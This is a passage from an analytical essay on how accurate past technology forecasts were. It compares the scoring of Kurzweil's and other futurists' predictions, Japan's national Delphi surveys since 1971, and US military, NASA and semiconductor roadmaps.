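The verdict on the rest often depended on interpretation. Heinlein predicted that a giant radar net run by an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb first marked this as correct, apparently because of autopilots. A reader objected that the sentence describes a central computer flying every plane, and Arb changed the verdict to ambiguous. The reader still considered it a clear miss, which would have lowered Heinlein's hit rate, because Karnofsky's calculation leaves out only ambiguous predictions.

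The software engineer Dan Luu, who has scored several futurists under much stricter rules, objects to this treatment of near misses because they are still misses. Luu also argues that many of the statements Arb counted as successes were not predictions at all. One was that people "may well" come to use computers fully for fostering creativity, which could not have turned out false. Another was a string of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. Others were claims only that some existing trend, such as concern about pollution, would grow.

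These objections are serious, and Arb's data collector agreed that most entries are far less precise than modern forecasting questions. Arb published its verdicts, so anyone can rescore the list, and it paid readers for corrections. Counting ambiguous cases as misses lowers the three writers' scores by 3 to 9 percentage points, which still leaves all three well above the futurists Luu scored. Excluding statements that could not have failed might lower the scores further, but nobody can say how much without reviewing the statements again.

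### The rival scores for Kurzweil

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil has made far more dated predictions about computers than any of these writers. He takes a technology that has been improving steadily and projects the improvement forward, which is similar to the advice Albright drew from Kahn and Wiener's successes. He also argues that progress in technology speeds up further progress. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he called his own track record "quite good" and credited this method. As evidence, he cited his forecast from the 1980s of a worldwide computer network that anybody could use to find information.

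Admirers put Kurzweil's accuracy at 86%, a figure from an article by Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him. Diamandis reached it by counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Without those 12, the figure is 78%, which is the share that Kurzweil himself called exactly right, according to Hines.

Volunteers rated Kurzweil's predictions much less favourably. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, asked them to rate the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2009. In 2020 Armstrong organised another assessment, this time of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019. The raters could choose "true", "weakly true", "cannot decide", "weakly false" or "false". According to Karnofsky's summary, favourable and unfavourable ratings were about equal for the predictions about 2009. For those about 2019, unfavourable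 ratings outnumbered favourable ones by almost three to one, and 52% of all ratings were "false".

The first assessment had only 506 ratings for 172 predictions, or about three per prediction. Armstrong rated every prediction, one volunteer rated 68% of them, and nobody else rated even half. The fall in accuracy between 2009 and 2019 is consistent with accuracy declining over longer horizons, but the two sets contained different predictions and had different raters.

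In the second assessment, 12% of all ratings were "true". Luu objects that people often quote this figure as the share of predictions that were true. Because the volunteers chose which predictions to rate, the two shares can differ widely. If nine people rate an easy success and only one rates a failure, 90% of the ratings are "true" but only half the predictions are. Luu instead averaged the ratings for each of the 105 predictions, counting "true" as 1 and "false" as 5. Only three averages (3%) round to "true", while 32 are 4.5 or higher.

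Luu is right that the 12% is not a hit rate, but the 3% depends on a very strict standard. If eight of ten volunteers call a prediction true and two call it false, the average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". A few harsh or careless raters can keep a prediction from being rated "true". Using the median rating would avoid this, and Luu accepts that a scorer could defend that choice.

Luu also scored Kurzweil's predictions, using the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had linked to. Reading each prediction as written, Luu judged 4 of 59 correct, or 7%. Adding a few items that arguably belonged in the count raised the score to 7 of 62, or 11%.

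| Scorer | Predictions | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamandis | 147 | A year or two late still counts | 86% right |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 about 2009 | Five-point scale | About as many favourable as unfavourable ratings |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 about 2019 | Five-point scale | 12% of ratings "true", 52% "false" |
| Luu | 59 from Wikipedia | True as written, or a miss | 7% right |

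The gap arises partly because scorers assessed different predictions and partly because they used different rules. Kurzweil predicted that before 2010 robotic leg supports would allow paraplegic people to walk. Luu counts this as a miss because, even if a prototype existed by then, such devices were still not in meaningful use in 2022. The prediction does not specify how many people would use them, so a scorer who judges feasibility rather than adoption could count it as a success.

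Whether another prediction came true depends on the quality required and the deadline. Kurzweil wrote around 1990 that in the early 2000s machines would turn speech into text so that deaf people could follow conversations. Luu judges that the software was very poor in 2010 and became usable, with major corrections, in about 2013. Mullins used a tolerance window of 30% of the horizon. By that standard, the prediction fails if "early 2000s" means 2005, because the window closes in mid-2009. If it means 2009, the window stays open until late 2014, and a lenient scorer could accept the software of 2013.

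Nearly any rule gives the same answer on a third prediction. In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that cochlear implants, which restore some hearing, would be in widespread use by 2019, and Luu marks this as correct. But implant rates had kept rising in a straight line, without accelerating, so the success is poor evidence for the theory behind Kurzweil's bolder claims.

Kurzweil's defenders usually argue that someone who makes daring predictions should be allowed a low hit rate. Karnofsky takes a version of this view, calling Kurzweil's record somewhere between mediocre and fine, too aggressive but with notable hits. Luu replies that the correct predictions on the Wikipedia list tended to be the cautious ones. Forecasters earn no credit for daring predictions if only their safe ones come true.

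Luu's reply is persuasive for that list, but the list is incomplete. It omits Kurzweil's 1990 prediction that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, which IBM's Deep Blue fulfilled in 1997. It also omits some bad failures, such as his prediction that life expectancy would exceed 100 by 2019. The 7% is therefore a strict score for one sample, not Kurzweil's lifetime hit rate. The 86% is harder to defend because it depends on both a lenient reading of what had happened and extra time for predictions to come true.

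### Why following trends often failed

Kurzweil's poor results seem to conflict with Albright's explanation of Kahn and Wiener's success, since both sets of predictions concern trends in computing. One difference is that Albright meant trends measured over a long period, while Kurzweil often assumed more growth than the data showed. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. The actual rate was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and it was not accelerating. Kurzweil also expected improvements in computer performance to accelerate, when chip engineers already expected progress to become harder.

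A forecaster can be right about a trend and still misjudge what people will do with the technology. Patrick Dixon, a British futurist, saw in 1998 that telephone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. He was roughly right about the cost, but people bought mobile phones and internet connections and did not need the extra lines.

Luu scored Dixon's predictions at 10% and those in the first half of a 1997 book by the physicist Michio Kaku at 3%. Other futurists, including Alvin Toffler, were mostly too vague to score. For comparison, Luu chose some people with better records. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon, got 4.5 out of 9 for his 2004 predictions about software. Bryan Caplan, an economist, had won all 23 of his public bets. Luu concludes that good forecasters know their subject in detail and study their own mistakes, while futurists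 tend to apply one big idea to subjects they know superficially.

This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the comparison can't establish it. Luu picked the successful forecasters from memory, knowing that they had done well. Yegge mostly looked five to ten years ahead, a much shorter horizon than many of the futurists chose. Caplan usually bet against other people's extreme claims, so someone who always predicted that nothing dramatic would happen would have won many of the same bets. Luu acknowledges most of these limits.

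### Futurists who scored themselves

Forecasters who grade their own profession tend to report higher hit rates. *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* (Hines, 2009) describes how Edward Cornish, the long-time editor of *The Futurist*, reviewed 34 forecasts from a 1967 issue of the magazine. He counted 23 hits and 11 misses, a hit rate of 68%.

Hines then assessed 107 forecasts for 2025 from a book he had written with Joseph Coates and John Mahaffie in the 1990s. He rated 71 of them, or 66%, as "on track", and noted that this was close to Cornish's figure. But Cornish was judging whether events had happened, while Hines was predicting, 16 years before the deadline, that they would. He classed only four of the forecasts as "already happening".

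To check for bias, Hines asked colleagues in the Association of Professional Futurists to rate the same forecasts, and more than a dozen did. On a scale of one to five, Hines gave the forecasts an average of 4.05 and his colleagues gave them 3.42. The largest gap was in the category about managing the world's environment and infrastructure, where his ratings averaged 4.50 and theirs 3.04. Hines suggested that his colleagues were too caught up in current events, and admitted that they could accuse him of ignoring reality in the hope of a happier future.

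The deadline has now passed, and some of the ratings look generous. Hines rated as on track the forecasts that ships would bring Antarctic icebergs to dry regions, that fuel cells would be a predominant source of power, and that factory-built housing would be the norm in rich countries. None of these had happened by 2025. He was right about useful machine translation. He was too pessimistic about at least one forecast, that machine learning would match or surpass human learning. He thought this needed "a boost", but AI has since come much closer to it.

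Hines later read Albright's paper and wondered why its hit rate was so much lower than the figures from his own profession, futurism. He regraded Kahn and Wiener's list strictly and got his figure of 49%, close to the Albright panel's result. He had graded his own forecasts much more generously, which suggests that self-interest explains part of the difference. The choice of predictions probably explains some of the rest.

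### Whether more effort produces better forecasts

Karnofsky argues that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and he studied old futurists because critics had replied that nobody can foresee such things. He answers that the three science-fiction writers made their predictions casually, with no probabilities and hardly any argument, and still got a fair share right. Forecasts of AI that could transform the economy draw on surveys of hundreds of researchers and on reports that took thousands of hours. Many of the people behind them have practised judging probabilities and tested their calibration. Karnofsky expects this to make the forecasts more reliable, and thinks that even a record like Asimov's would justify taking them seriously.

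The older records give little evidence that effort helps. Kahn and Wiener drew on years of institutional research and got about 45% right, close to what Asimov and Clarke managed in essays and interviews. Kaku interviewed more than 150 scientists but scored 3% under Luu's strict rules. Because these sets of predictions differ in difficulty, time horizon and scoring rules, they don't show that effort is useless, only that a forecaster can work hard and still do no better than a good amateur.

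Luu objects to the kind of work involved. Karnofsky relies partly on a report that models when AI might transform the economy. The model's probability that this happens by 2100 ranges from 34% to 88%, depending on how much more computing power a dollar buys after 2025. According to Luu, someone without deep expertise in computer hardware estimated that quantity, so the thousands of hours spent on the surrounding work add little knowledge. Stating the result as a probability may even make a guess look better founded than it is.

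That criticism is fair about the precision of the result, but unlike Asimov's essays, a model of this kind shows which assumption matters most, so a hardware specialist can dispute the figure and see how the answer changes. Some readers also worried that institutions put much of their effort into looking respectable. Arb's data collector answered that this bias seemed fairly small in Open Philanthropy's work, and that the novelists had a huge bias towards entertaining readers at the expense of accuracy.

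Karnofsky's fallback position, that a hit rate of about half would be enough, is weaker than it looks because a hit rate covers a whole collection of predictions, most of them much less dramatic than the arrival of machines that transform the economy. Heinlein got 42% of his easier predictions right but only one of his 17 difficult ones, so his overall hit rate would have greatly overstated the reliability of his most ambitious claims.

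## Japan's national Delphi surveys since 1971

About every five years since 1971, the Japanese government has asked large panels of experts when hundreds of specific technologies will arrive, and about 20 years later other panels have judged the forecasts. Such checks are unusual, since futurists rarely return to their old predictions and those who do tend to mark them generously. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, describes Japan as the only country with an unbroken series of this kind. The series allows comparison of successive generations of experts who answered similar questions in a similar way.

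### How the surveys work

Committees of specialists write short descriptions of possible developments, called topics, in fields from materials to medicine. One topic in 1971 was the development of solar-cell materials that convert more than 20% of the energy in sunlight. Another was a traffic control system that would keep cars flowing smoothly through large cities. Researchers and engineers then rate each topic's importance and say when they expect it to happen, usually within 30 years. They answer in two Delphi rounds, and the organisers publish the median date.

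The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), where Yokoo works, took over the series with the 1991 survey. The eleventh survey (2019) had about 5,300 respondents, according to NISTEP's overview, and its invitation to the twelfth (2024) lists about 836 topics looking as far ahead as 2055.

The committees for each new survey also grade topics from earlier surveys as fully, partly or not realised. NISTEP's *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997) allows "partly realised" when only some parts of a topic have happened, when developers have met part of a requirement, or when the wording contains no number and is open to interpretation. The grade therefore covers both partial progress and topics too vague to judge.

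### How many topics came true

The Institute for Future Engineering helps NISTEP run the series. Its *Study about the Realization Rate of the Delphi Survey* charts the grades given about 20 years after each of the first five surveys. The table combines these grades with the numbers of topics and respondents from NISTEP's *The Fifth Technology Forecast Survey* (1992), and corrects an error in the row for 1976.

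| Survey | Topics | Respondents | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 2,482 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1976 | 656 | 1,316 | 21% | 42% | 37% |
| 1982 | 800 | 1,727 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1986 | 1,071 | 2,007 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1991 | 1,149 | 2,385 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

NISTEP counted 114 of the 1976 survey's 549 topics as fully realised, 232 as partly realised and 203 as not realised. The chart shows 63% as partly realised, which is actually the total for the first two grades, and 16% as not realised. The mistake made the 1976 survey appear to have the fewest failures, when it had slightly more than any of the others.

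With the error corrected, the share of topics at least partly realised is 64%, 63%, 71%, 71% and 68%. Full realisation fell by almost two-thirds between the 1971 and 1991 surveys, but outright failures did not become more common. Cuhls (2016), in *Shaping the Future*, gives combined rates of 69%, 68%, 73% and 66% for the first four surveys. These differ from the corrected figures by up to five percentage points, so small changes from one survey to the next mean little.

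The count for 1976 also leaves out 107 topics. NISTEP excluded topics dated after 1996 that had not yet happened, but included equally late topics that had already at least partly happened. This could have inflated the rates, but the effect was small. Among topics dated 1995 or earlier, about 22% were fully realised, compared with the published 21%. The same check on the 1971 survey changes almost nothing.

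### Whether they came true on time

A topic counts as realised if it happened at any time before the assessment, even if it was ten years late. Yokoo explains that the panels did not compare predicted and actual years because it was often difficult to say exactly when a topic was realised. The evaluations therefore don't measure timing errors. The nearest substitute is NISTEP's breakdown of the 1996 grades by the date the experts had predicted.

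| Predicted date | 1971 survey: fully | 1971 survey: at least partly | 1976 survey: fully | 1976 survey: at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1985 | 37% | 76% | 40% | 87% |
| 1986–1990 | 20% | 59% | 28% | 71% |
| 1991–1995 | 9% | 35% | 16% | 54% |
| 1996–2000 | 9% | 26% | 7% | 30% |

(The 1976 survey's figures in the top row cover all dates up to 1985, and only 15 topics.)

If only full realisation counts, the experts were much too optimistic. Had their median dates been unbiased, about half of the topics would have been realised by those dates. Even with at least 11 extra years, only 37% of the topics that the 1971 panels expected between 1981 and 1985 were fully realised. Across all topics dated 1995 or earlier, at most 26% in the 1971 survey and 22% in the 1976 survey were fully realised on time.

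Counting partly realised topics makes the forecast dates look more accurate, but mostly because topics had extra time after those dates to be realised. Among topics forecast for 1991 to 1995, which had at most five extra years, 35% of those from the 1971 survey and 54% of those from the 1976 survey were at least partly realised.

Some topics reappeared in several surveys, each time with a later date. In the 1976 survey, experts expected a practical method of stopping cancer from spreading by 1993. In 1982, one panel expected it by 1999 and another by 2003. The dates moved to 2002 and 2005 in the 1986 survey, and to 2007 and 2011 in the 1991 survey. In the ninth survey, published in 2010, experts predicted that a suitable drug would exist by 2023 and be in general use by 2032. From 1976 to 2010, experts in these surveys predicted that development of such a treatment was 13 to 21 years away.

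The experts also missed breakthroughs. In the sixth survey, they predicted that cloning livestock from body cells would become possible in 2015. In February 1997, shortly after they answered, scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned this way. The 1971 panels had been closer, expecting a similar technique for laboratory animals by 2000. Yokoo attributes such misses to using the median, which can hide a minority who see a breakthrough coming.

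A second round of questions does little to correct errors of this size. *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, by Yokoo and Koshiba, found that the second round changed the median date for about a fifth of topics, usually making it two or three years later. The range of answers narrowed to around five years for about half of the topics. As in Dalkey's experiments, the narrower range understates the uncertainty, given how far the earlier dates had slipped.

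### Which fields did best, and why topics failed

The ranking of fields depends on whether partly realised topics count, as these results from the 1976 survey show.

| Field | Topics assessed | Fully realised | At least partly realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 18 | 44% | 94% |
| Information | 53 | 42% | 64% |
| Health and medical care | 41 | 17% | 83% |
| Energy | 21 | 14% | 24% |
| Transport | 20 | 5% | 40% |
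| All fields | 549 | 21% | 63% |

Information technology topics were fully realised at more than twice the rate of medical topics, but medicine had the higher rate when partial successes counted. Information technology topics were more likely to succeed or fail outright, while medical research often made some progress without reaching the stated goal. Space did well on both measures, but governments run most space programmes, so the experts were partly forecasting whether governments would carry out their own plans.

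Panels in 1971 expected a worldwide reservation system for transport and large hotels by 1980, and direct access to foreign databanks by 1987. Yokoo counts both among the network services that later became familiar through the internet, though none of the early surveys used that word.

Energy forecasts did badly in the 1976 survey, which took place soon after the oil crisis and included many topics about replacing oil. Oil prices later settled down, which the experts could hardly have foreseen, and alternatives such as liquid fuel from coal became too expensive. Topics involving nuclear power also ran into social opposition.

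Technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure overall, and assessors cited it for more than three-quarters of the unrealised medical topics in the first five surveys. In communications, a rival technology often arrived first. The 1991 panels expected an international network of digital telephone lines (ISDN) to reach almost every country by 2004. Experts in the 1986 survey expected people to receive electronic newspapers through broadcasting by 2001, and assessors later attributed the failure to a lack of need. Newspapers did become electronic, but people read them on the internet. In both cases the experts foresaw the demand but expected the wrong technology to meet it.

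### Why full realisation fell

The Institute for Future Engineering attributes much of the fall to a change in the mix of topics. The share of topics about explaining natural phenomena rose from 1% in 1971 to 6% in 1991, and the share about widespread use rose from 19% to 27%. Assessors often grade topics about widespread use "partly realised" because adoption is harder to judge than feasibility.

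This change is too small to explain the whole fall. If no topic of either kind was ever fully realised, the other topics, which made up 80% of the total in 1971, must have had a success rate of 35% to produce that year's overall figure of 28%. In 1991 those other topics made up 67% of the total, so the same success rate would have given 23% overall, compared with the actual 10%.

The forecast dates also moved further into the future. Short-term forecasts made up 24% of topics in 1971 and 32% in 1976, but only 2% in 1991. NISTEP reported that 80% of the 1991 topics had forecast dates between 2001 and 2010, so many had only just reached those dates when panels graded them at the end of 2009.

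In the 1976 survey, 16% of the topics dated 15 to 19 years ahead had been fully realised after 20 years, compared with 21% of all topics. If all the 1991 topics had been dated that far ahead and had done equally well, the overall rate for 1991 would have been 16% instead of 10%. Later dates could therefore explain about half of the fall from 21% to 10%.

Stricter grading probably explains some of the rest. NISTEP's committees reassessed the 1971 survey in 1996 and rated 26% of topics fully realised, down from 28% in an earlier assessment. With more time for technologies to arrive, the share should have risen if both groups had used the same standard and topics. The difference is small, but it shows that the grades depend on who is judging and which topics they include.

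The share of topics not even partly realised fell from 37% for the 1976 survey to 32% for the 1991 survey. It should have risen if technical progress had slowed or the experts had become much worse at picking feasible topics. The decline in full realisation is therefore weak evidence that forecasting got worse, though "partly realised" is so broad a category that it could hide some deterioration.

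Expertise may also affect the accuracy of forecasts. In *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology as Influenced by the Expertise*, Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997) compared specialists with less expert respondents in the 1991 survey and concluded that panels made up only of experts would be more reliable. Most of the developments were not expected until after 2000, so they could not test which group's dates were more accurate. NISTEP and Fraunhofer ISI, a German research institute, compared Japanese forecasts with those from a similar German survey in the early 1990s, but they did not compare either set with what happened, so their work does not measure accuracy either.

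### How generous the grades were

The assessors were specialists recruited to write the next survey in the same fields. They knew enough to judge technical topics, but they also had reasons to present their field's progress favourably, and none of the evaluations had outsiders check their judgements.

Some of the grades look lenient. NISTEP's list of topics realised early, as of 1996, includes collecting data with unmanned probes around Uranus, Neptune and Pluto and outside the solar system. Probes had passed Uranus and Neptune by then, but none reached Pluto until 2015. The list also includes technology for translating English documents, which the 1976 panels expected in 1999. Mullins judged that a similar forecast from the 1964 RAND study was fulfilled in 2009.

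Counting partly realised topics as realised makes an even bigger difference to claims that technologies arrived early. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the 1991 survey that panels judged to have been realised more than five years early, but all 13 were only partly realised in 2009. They include space tourism around the Earth, a direct connection between brain and computer, and artificial intelligence that imitates human thought.

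Topics considered important also seem more likely to be judged partly realised. Of the 1971 topics that respondents rated most important, 78% were at least partly realised by 1996, compared with 32% of the least important. The gap in full realisation was much smaller, at 24% against 16%. Important goals may attract more money and researchers, which would give assessors some progress to recognise even when the goal remains distant.

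### The surveys of the 1990s

NISTEP commissioned a more thorough evaluation, described in the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the Status of Realization of Future Science and Technology* (2022), and published it in Kurogi and Yokoo's *Evaluation of Long-Term Perspectives on S&T* (2023). It covered 1,596 topics: 1,065 from the seventh survey, published in 2001; 384 that appeared only in the sixth; and 147 from the 1991 survey that had not been realised by 2009.

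Researchers first looked for evidence such as press releases and news articles, which makes the grades easier to check. For topics they could not settle objectively, they sent experts an online questionnaire. Specialists then made the final decisions in meetings and interviews. The questionnaire concentrated on topics initially graded as unrealised or unclear, which gave apparent failures an extra chance to be upgraded. However, the final reviewers also checked the earlier grades, so they could have corrected some topics wrongly graded as realised.

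About 70% of the topics were at least partly realised, close to the roughly two-thirds in earlier evaluations. The old failures from 1991 make the comparison less direct. If the 70% covers all 1,596 topics, the rate for the sixth and seventh surveys alone is between about 67%, if every old failure had since been realised, and 77%, if none had. The figure combines full and partial realisation, so it does not show whether full realisation continued to decline.

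NISTEP's *Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2005) began asking for two dates, one for when a technology would work and another for when people could use it in products or services. This should make surveys from 2005 onward easier to judge, because assessors will be able to score the two dates separately instead of calling a working prototype a partial success.

Cuhls, who worked on the German surveys, rejects this kind of scoring. Governments use the results to choose what to support, and they may abandon a technology because they conclude from a survey that it is undesirable. A forecast that fails for this reason has been useful. The argument is a sound defence of the surveys' value to planners, but it also weakens successful forecasts as evidence of foresight. In 1972, ministries used the Delphi results to encourage Japanese companies to invest in fax machines. When a government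 acts on a forecast in this way, the forecast's later success partly reflects the money and effort it attracted.

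## Government and industry roadmaps from 1945 to 2000

A roadmap is a dated plan of expected technical advances, issued by an agency or industry that also helps bring them about. Forecasting is more closely tied to funding in roadmaps than in Japan's surveys, so accurate dates may reflect the issuer's money and influence as well as its understanding of the technology.

In 1944, General Henry Arnold, commander of the US Army Air Forces, requested a study that became the model for American military forecasts. In *Prophecy Fulfilled*, Gorn (1994) describes how the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán recruited about three dozen scientists and engineers, toured captured German laboratories and delivered *Toward New Horizons* in December 1945. The group predicted supersonic aircraft, pilotless weapons with ranges of thousands of miles, target-seeking missiles and flight in any weather, all of which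 became possible. Von Kármán also thought nuclear power could keep aircraft flying continuously over immense distances, which no air force has achieved.

Von Kármán also used the study to request money. He wanted the air forces to spend 5% of their annual wartime budget on research, equal to a quarter of a peacetime budget one-fifth the size, and proposed new research centres for supersonic, pilotless and nuclear aircraft. According to a history published by Air University, postwar leaders supported his detailed suggestions and the Air Force eventually institutionalised them. Work had already begun on some of the predicted technology. Bell Aircraft had held a contract since March 1945 for the rocket plane that broke the sound barrier in 1947, and German engineers had made drawings and calculations for a transoceanic rocket. The study's successes are therefore weak evidence of how well the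 group could have predicted technologies that the Air Force did not fund.

### NASA's forecasts of 1976

In June 1974 NASA's administrator, James Fletcher, commissioned a study of the civilian space programme over the next 25 years. The resulting report, *Outlook for Space* (1976), recommended activities for 1980 to 2000 and gave priority to practical benefits, such as better food production and new energy sources, alongside exploration and research for future missions. A task group from seven NASA centres prepared a more technical volume, *A Forecast of Space Technology 1980-2000* (1976), on the equipment that such missions could use.

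Mullins scored 19 of 28 forecasts (68%) from NASA's *Outlook for Space* as successes, and 15 of 37 (41%) from the technical volume. Mullins classed the first document as quantitative trend analysis, which extends measured quantities into the future, and the second as qualitative trend analysis, which reasons from the general direction of progress. The use of numbers may explain part of the gap, but two United Nations documents in the quantitative group scored only 43% and 20%. The samples are also small, so chance alone leaves a plausible range of about 49% to 82% for *Outlook for Space* and 26% to 57% for the technical volume.

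All 28 forecasts in *Outlook for Space* needed some interpretation before the auditors could settle them, and 22 needed a moderate amount. In the technical volume, the auditors judged that a robotics forecast for 1995 had come true in 1961, 14 years before NASA made it. They and the forecasters almost certainly had different things in mind. Of the other 36 forecasts in that volume, 25 had come true by the time of the audit, but only 15 within the 30% window. The timing errors averaged about seven years, and early and late arrivals nearly cancelled out.

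Some of these successes reflect NASA's own plans, as with the space topics in Japan's surveys. But it could not guarantee its budget or make a difficult device work on schedule. One sensor that *Outlook for Space* forecast for about 1987 did not arrive until 2016.

### The Army's forecast of 1992

The US Army paid for a much broader forecast, the National Academies' *STAR 21* (1992). *STAR 21* tried to identify technology that would be available within 10 to 15 years, so that Army systems could include it by 2020. It covered eight fields, from computing and biotechnology to engines and weather. A separate panel considered research trends about 30 years ahead.

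For *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21*, Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008) asked senior Army scientists to judge the predictions in their own specialities. The scientists also graded each section, and STAR21 received a C overall. The table counts the entries in the review's five lists.

| Verdict in 2008 | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| About right | 28 | Computer speeds, biological sensors, more efficient diesel engines |
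| Progress underestimated | 6 | Computer memory, distributed processing, optical electronics |
| Progress overestimated | 27 | Electromagnetic guns, automatic target recognition, combining data from different sensors |
| Wrong | 23 | A special computer language for battle control, making chips near the front line |
| Missed | 22 | The Web and personal computers, wireless technology, small satellite-navigation receivers |

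The lists contain 106 entries, although the review's summary gives a total of 104. About a quarter are in the "about right" list, but this is not a hit rate, because 22 of the entries are developments the committees never predicted. The committees got 28 of the other 84 entries about right, or 33%. Adding the six whose progress they underestimated gives 40%. An army that wants to avoid surprises has good reason to count missed technologies, but counting them makes the study look worse than forecasts scored only on the predictions they contained.

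Some of the verdicts look harsh. Small drones and satellite navigation appeared in companion volumes that the experts were not reviewing. The review lists neural networks as both overestimated and wrong because they had not taken hold, at least in the Army, but within a few years they had become the basis of most AI. The committees got the timing wrong, but the technology they picked was much more important than the verdict suggests. The experts also dismissed RISC, a simplified processor design, as having come and gone, although most mobile phones already used it.

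The committees for the Army study, which ran from 1988 to 1992, missed the biggest change of the period. They expected more information and more networks on the battlefield, but did not foresee how the Internet, personal devices and wireless links would affect daily life. By 2008 soldiers were using blogs to exchange battlefield experiences. An Air Force forecast from 1995 did include the Internet, wireless networks and handheld satellite navigation, but people were already using web browsers by then. The few years' delay made the forecast much easier, so an agency might gain more from frequent updates than from a more elaborate study.

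The lists also contain 50 entries that were overestimated or wrong, but only six where progress was faster than expected. One possible reason is that such studies help to win funding. The Army scientists told Lyons, Chait and Willcox that they already knew the trends in their fields, and valued the study because it helped them justify their budgets. Lyons, Chait and Valdes (2009), in *Forecasting Science and Technology for the Department of Defense*, report that the study made budget proposals more credible, and they warn that committee members may promote their own areas. A forecast that supports a funding request needs a more sceptical reading than one whose authors have nothing to gain, though none of this proves that the forecasters exaggerated.

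### How forecasts for 2020 scored 76%

A later review of military forecasts gave a much more favourable result. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) covers 81 predictions from the 1990s about the technology of ground warfare in 2020. The predictions came from a think-tank report, a magazine article, a book, an Army project and a novel by the Army intelligence officer Ralph Peters. Between four and ten senior Army scientists, from a panel of ten, scored each prediction from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76.

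Partial credit accounts for little of this result. The scientists scored 71 of the 81 predictions as either 0 or 1, and the published counts imply that between 56 and 59 were entirely true. Counting only those, the hit rate would be between 69% and 73%. Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of the predictions pointed to promising research, but this figure includes predictions about systems that did not yet exist, so it measures the choice of subjects more than the accuracy of the forecasts.

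The definition of success matters more. Kott and Perconti counted a prediction as correct if, by 2020, a system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally, in any technologically developed country. They chose this standard because armies often wait for a war before buying new equipment in quantity, and they wanted to judge technology separately from politics. The standard is a reasonable way to score feasibility, but it reveals little about whether an army could afford the system or rely on it. The 2008 reviewers applied a stricter standard to the Army study and listed its prediction of walking robots as wrong because the Army had not adopted them, even though developers had built some.

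Kott and Perconti's rule also gives full credit for early arrivals, however early, which a tolerance window would not. Some of the predicted technologies existed before the forecasters wrote about them. They predicted that multispectral sensors, which record several bands of light, would be available, but satellites had carried them since the 1970s. They also predicted that drones would serve as scouts, as drones already had in the Gulf War of 1991. The average is not compared with a baseline that would account for such easy predictions.

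Some of the 81 predictions contradict each other. Peters expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon expected no such guns on ground or air platforms. If one of these predictions is entirely true and the other false, the pair averages 0.5 whichever is right. Mixing forecasters prevents one unusually good author from dominating the score, but it means the score describes no single forecaster.

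Kott and Perconti also removed caveats. If a forecaster had written that a technology might be available given enough progress in research, they scored this as a claim that it would be available. This could have lowered or raised the average score, because cautious forecasters took the full penalty when a possibility did not materialise and got full credit when it did. The change also makes it impossible to check the forecasters' calibration.

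Other choices probably raised the score. Kott and Perconti left out predictions too vague to judge and did not count technologies the forecasters had missed. When the judges disagreed, they generally took the prevailing view instead of the average, giving special weight to the judges they considered most knowledgeable. They acknowledge that the judges had to guess what some predictions meant, and they call the lack of data on missed technologies a more serious limitation.

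Information technologies scored 0.87 on average and physical technologies 0.65. Within these groups, sensing scored 0.95 and weapons aimed at visible targets scored 0.50. The gap between information and physical technologies is unlikely to be due to chance and resembles the one Albright found in Kahn and Wiener's forecasts. But the Army study's worst omissions were in computing and communications. This is compatible with the high scores for information technologies, because forecasters can be right about most of the systems they name and still overlook the most important ones.

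In a 2019 War on the Rocks article, *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, Kott defended long-range forecasting. He argued that the Army should have foreseen in the 1990s that the technology for Future Combat Systems, its plan for a networked force of vehicles and robots, was decades away. But under his scoring rule, one tested system anywhere in the world counts as success, so a forecast that was accurate by that rule might not have warned the Army. In the 1990s, a gun that used electrical energy to ignite its propellant seemed certain to be part of the programme, but Lyons and colleagues report that the Army dropped it because the igniter needed too much power to be practical on a vehicle.

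### The semiconductor industry's targets

Chipmakers had far more control over their forecasts. In 1992 the US Semiconductor Industry Association brought companies, universities and government laboratories together to plan future generations of chips. They published the *National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* in 1994, and industry groups from Europe and Asia later joined. The roadmap gave dates for making transistors and wiring smaller, in line with Moore's law, the expectation that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate.

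To introduce a new generation of chips, a chip maker needs machines that print finer patterns, light-sensitive chemicals that can record them and instruments that can find smaller defects, and it buys most of these from other companies. A supplier that develops its product too early has no customers, and one that is late delays everyone else. The roadmap published dates, so all of these companies knew when to be ready. It also marked targets that no known manufacturing method could meet, which helped researchers decide where to concentrate. Once companies believed that their rivals would meet a date, they had a strong reason to meet it too.

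The table compares the 1994 targets with the years Intel, then the largest chip maker, began producing each generation. Sizes are in nanometres (nm), or billionths of a metre.

| Target size | Roadmap date | Intel production | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | 1998 | 1997 | −1 |
| 180 nm | 2001 | 1999 | −2 |
| 130 nm | 2004 | 2001 | −3 |
| 100 nm (90 nm in practice) | 2007 | 2003 | −4 |
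| 70 nm (65 nm in practice) | 2010 | 2005 | −5 |

Intel reached every generation early, and its lead grew by a year each time. With a 30% tolerance window, the last two forecasts would count as misses because the technology arrived too soon. The later comparisons are less precise because manufacturers increasingly used these sizes as names for a generation instead of exact measurements, but the roadmap clearly did not overestimate the pace of miniaturisation.

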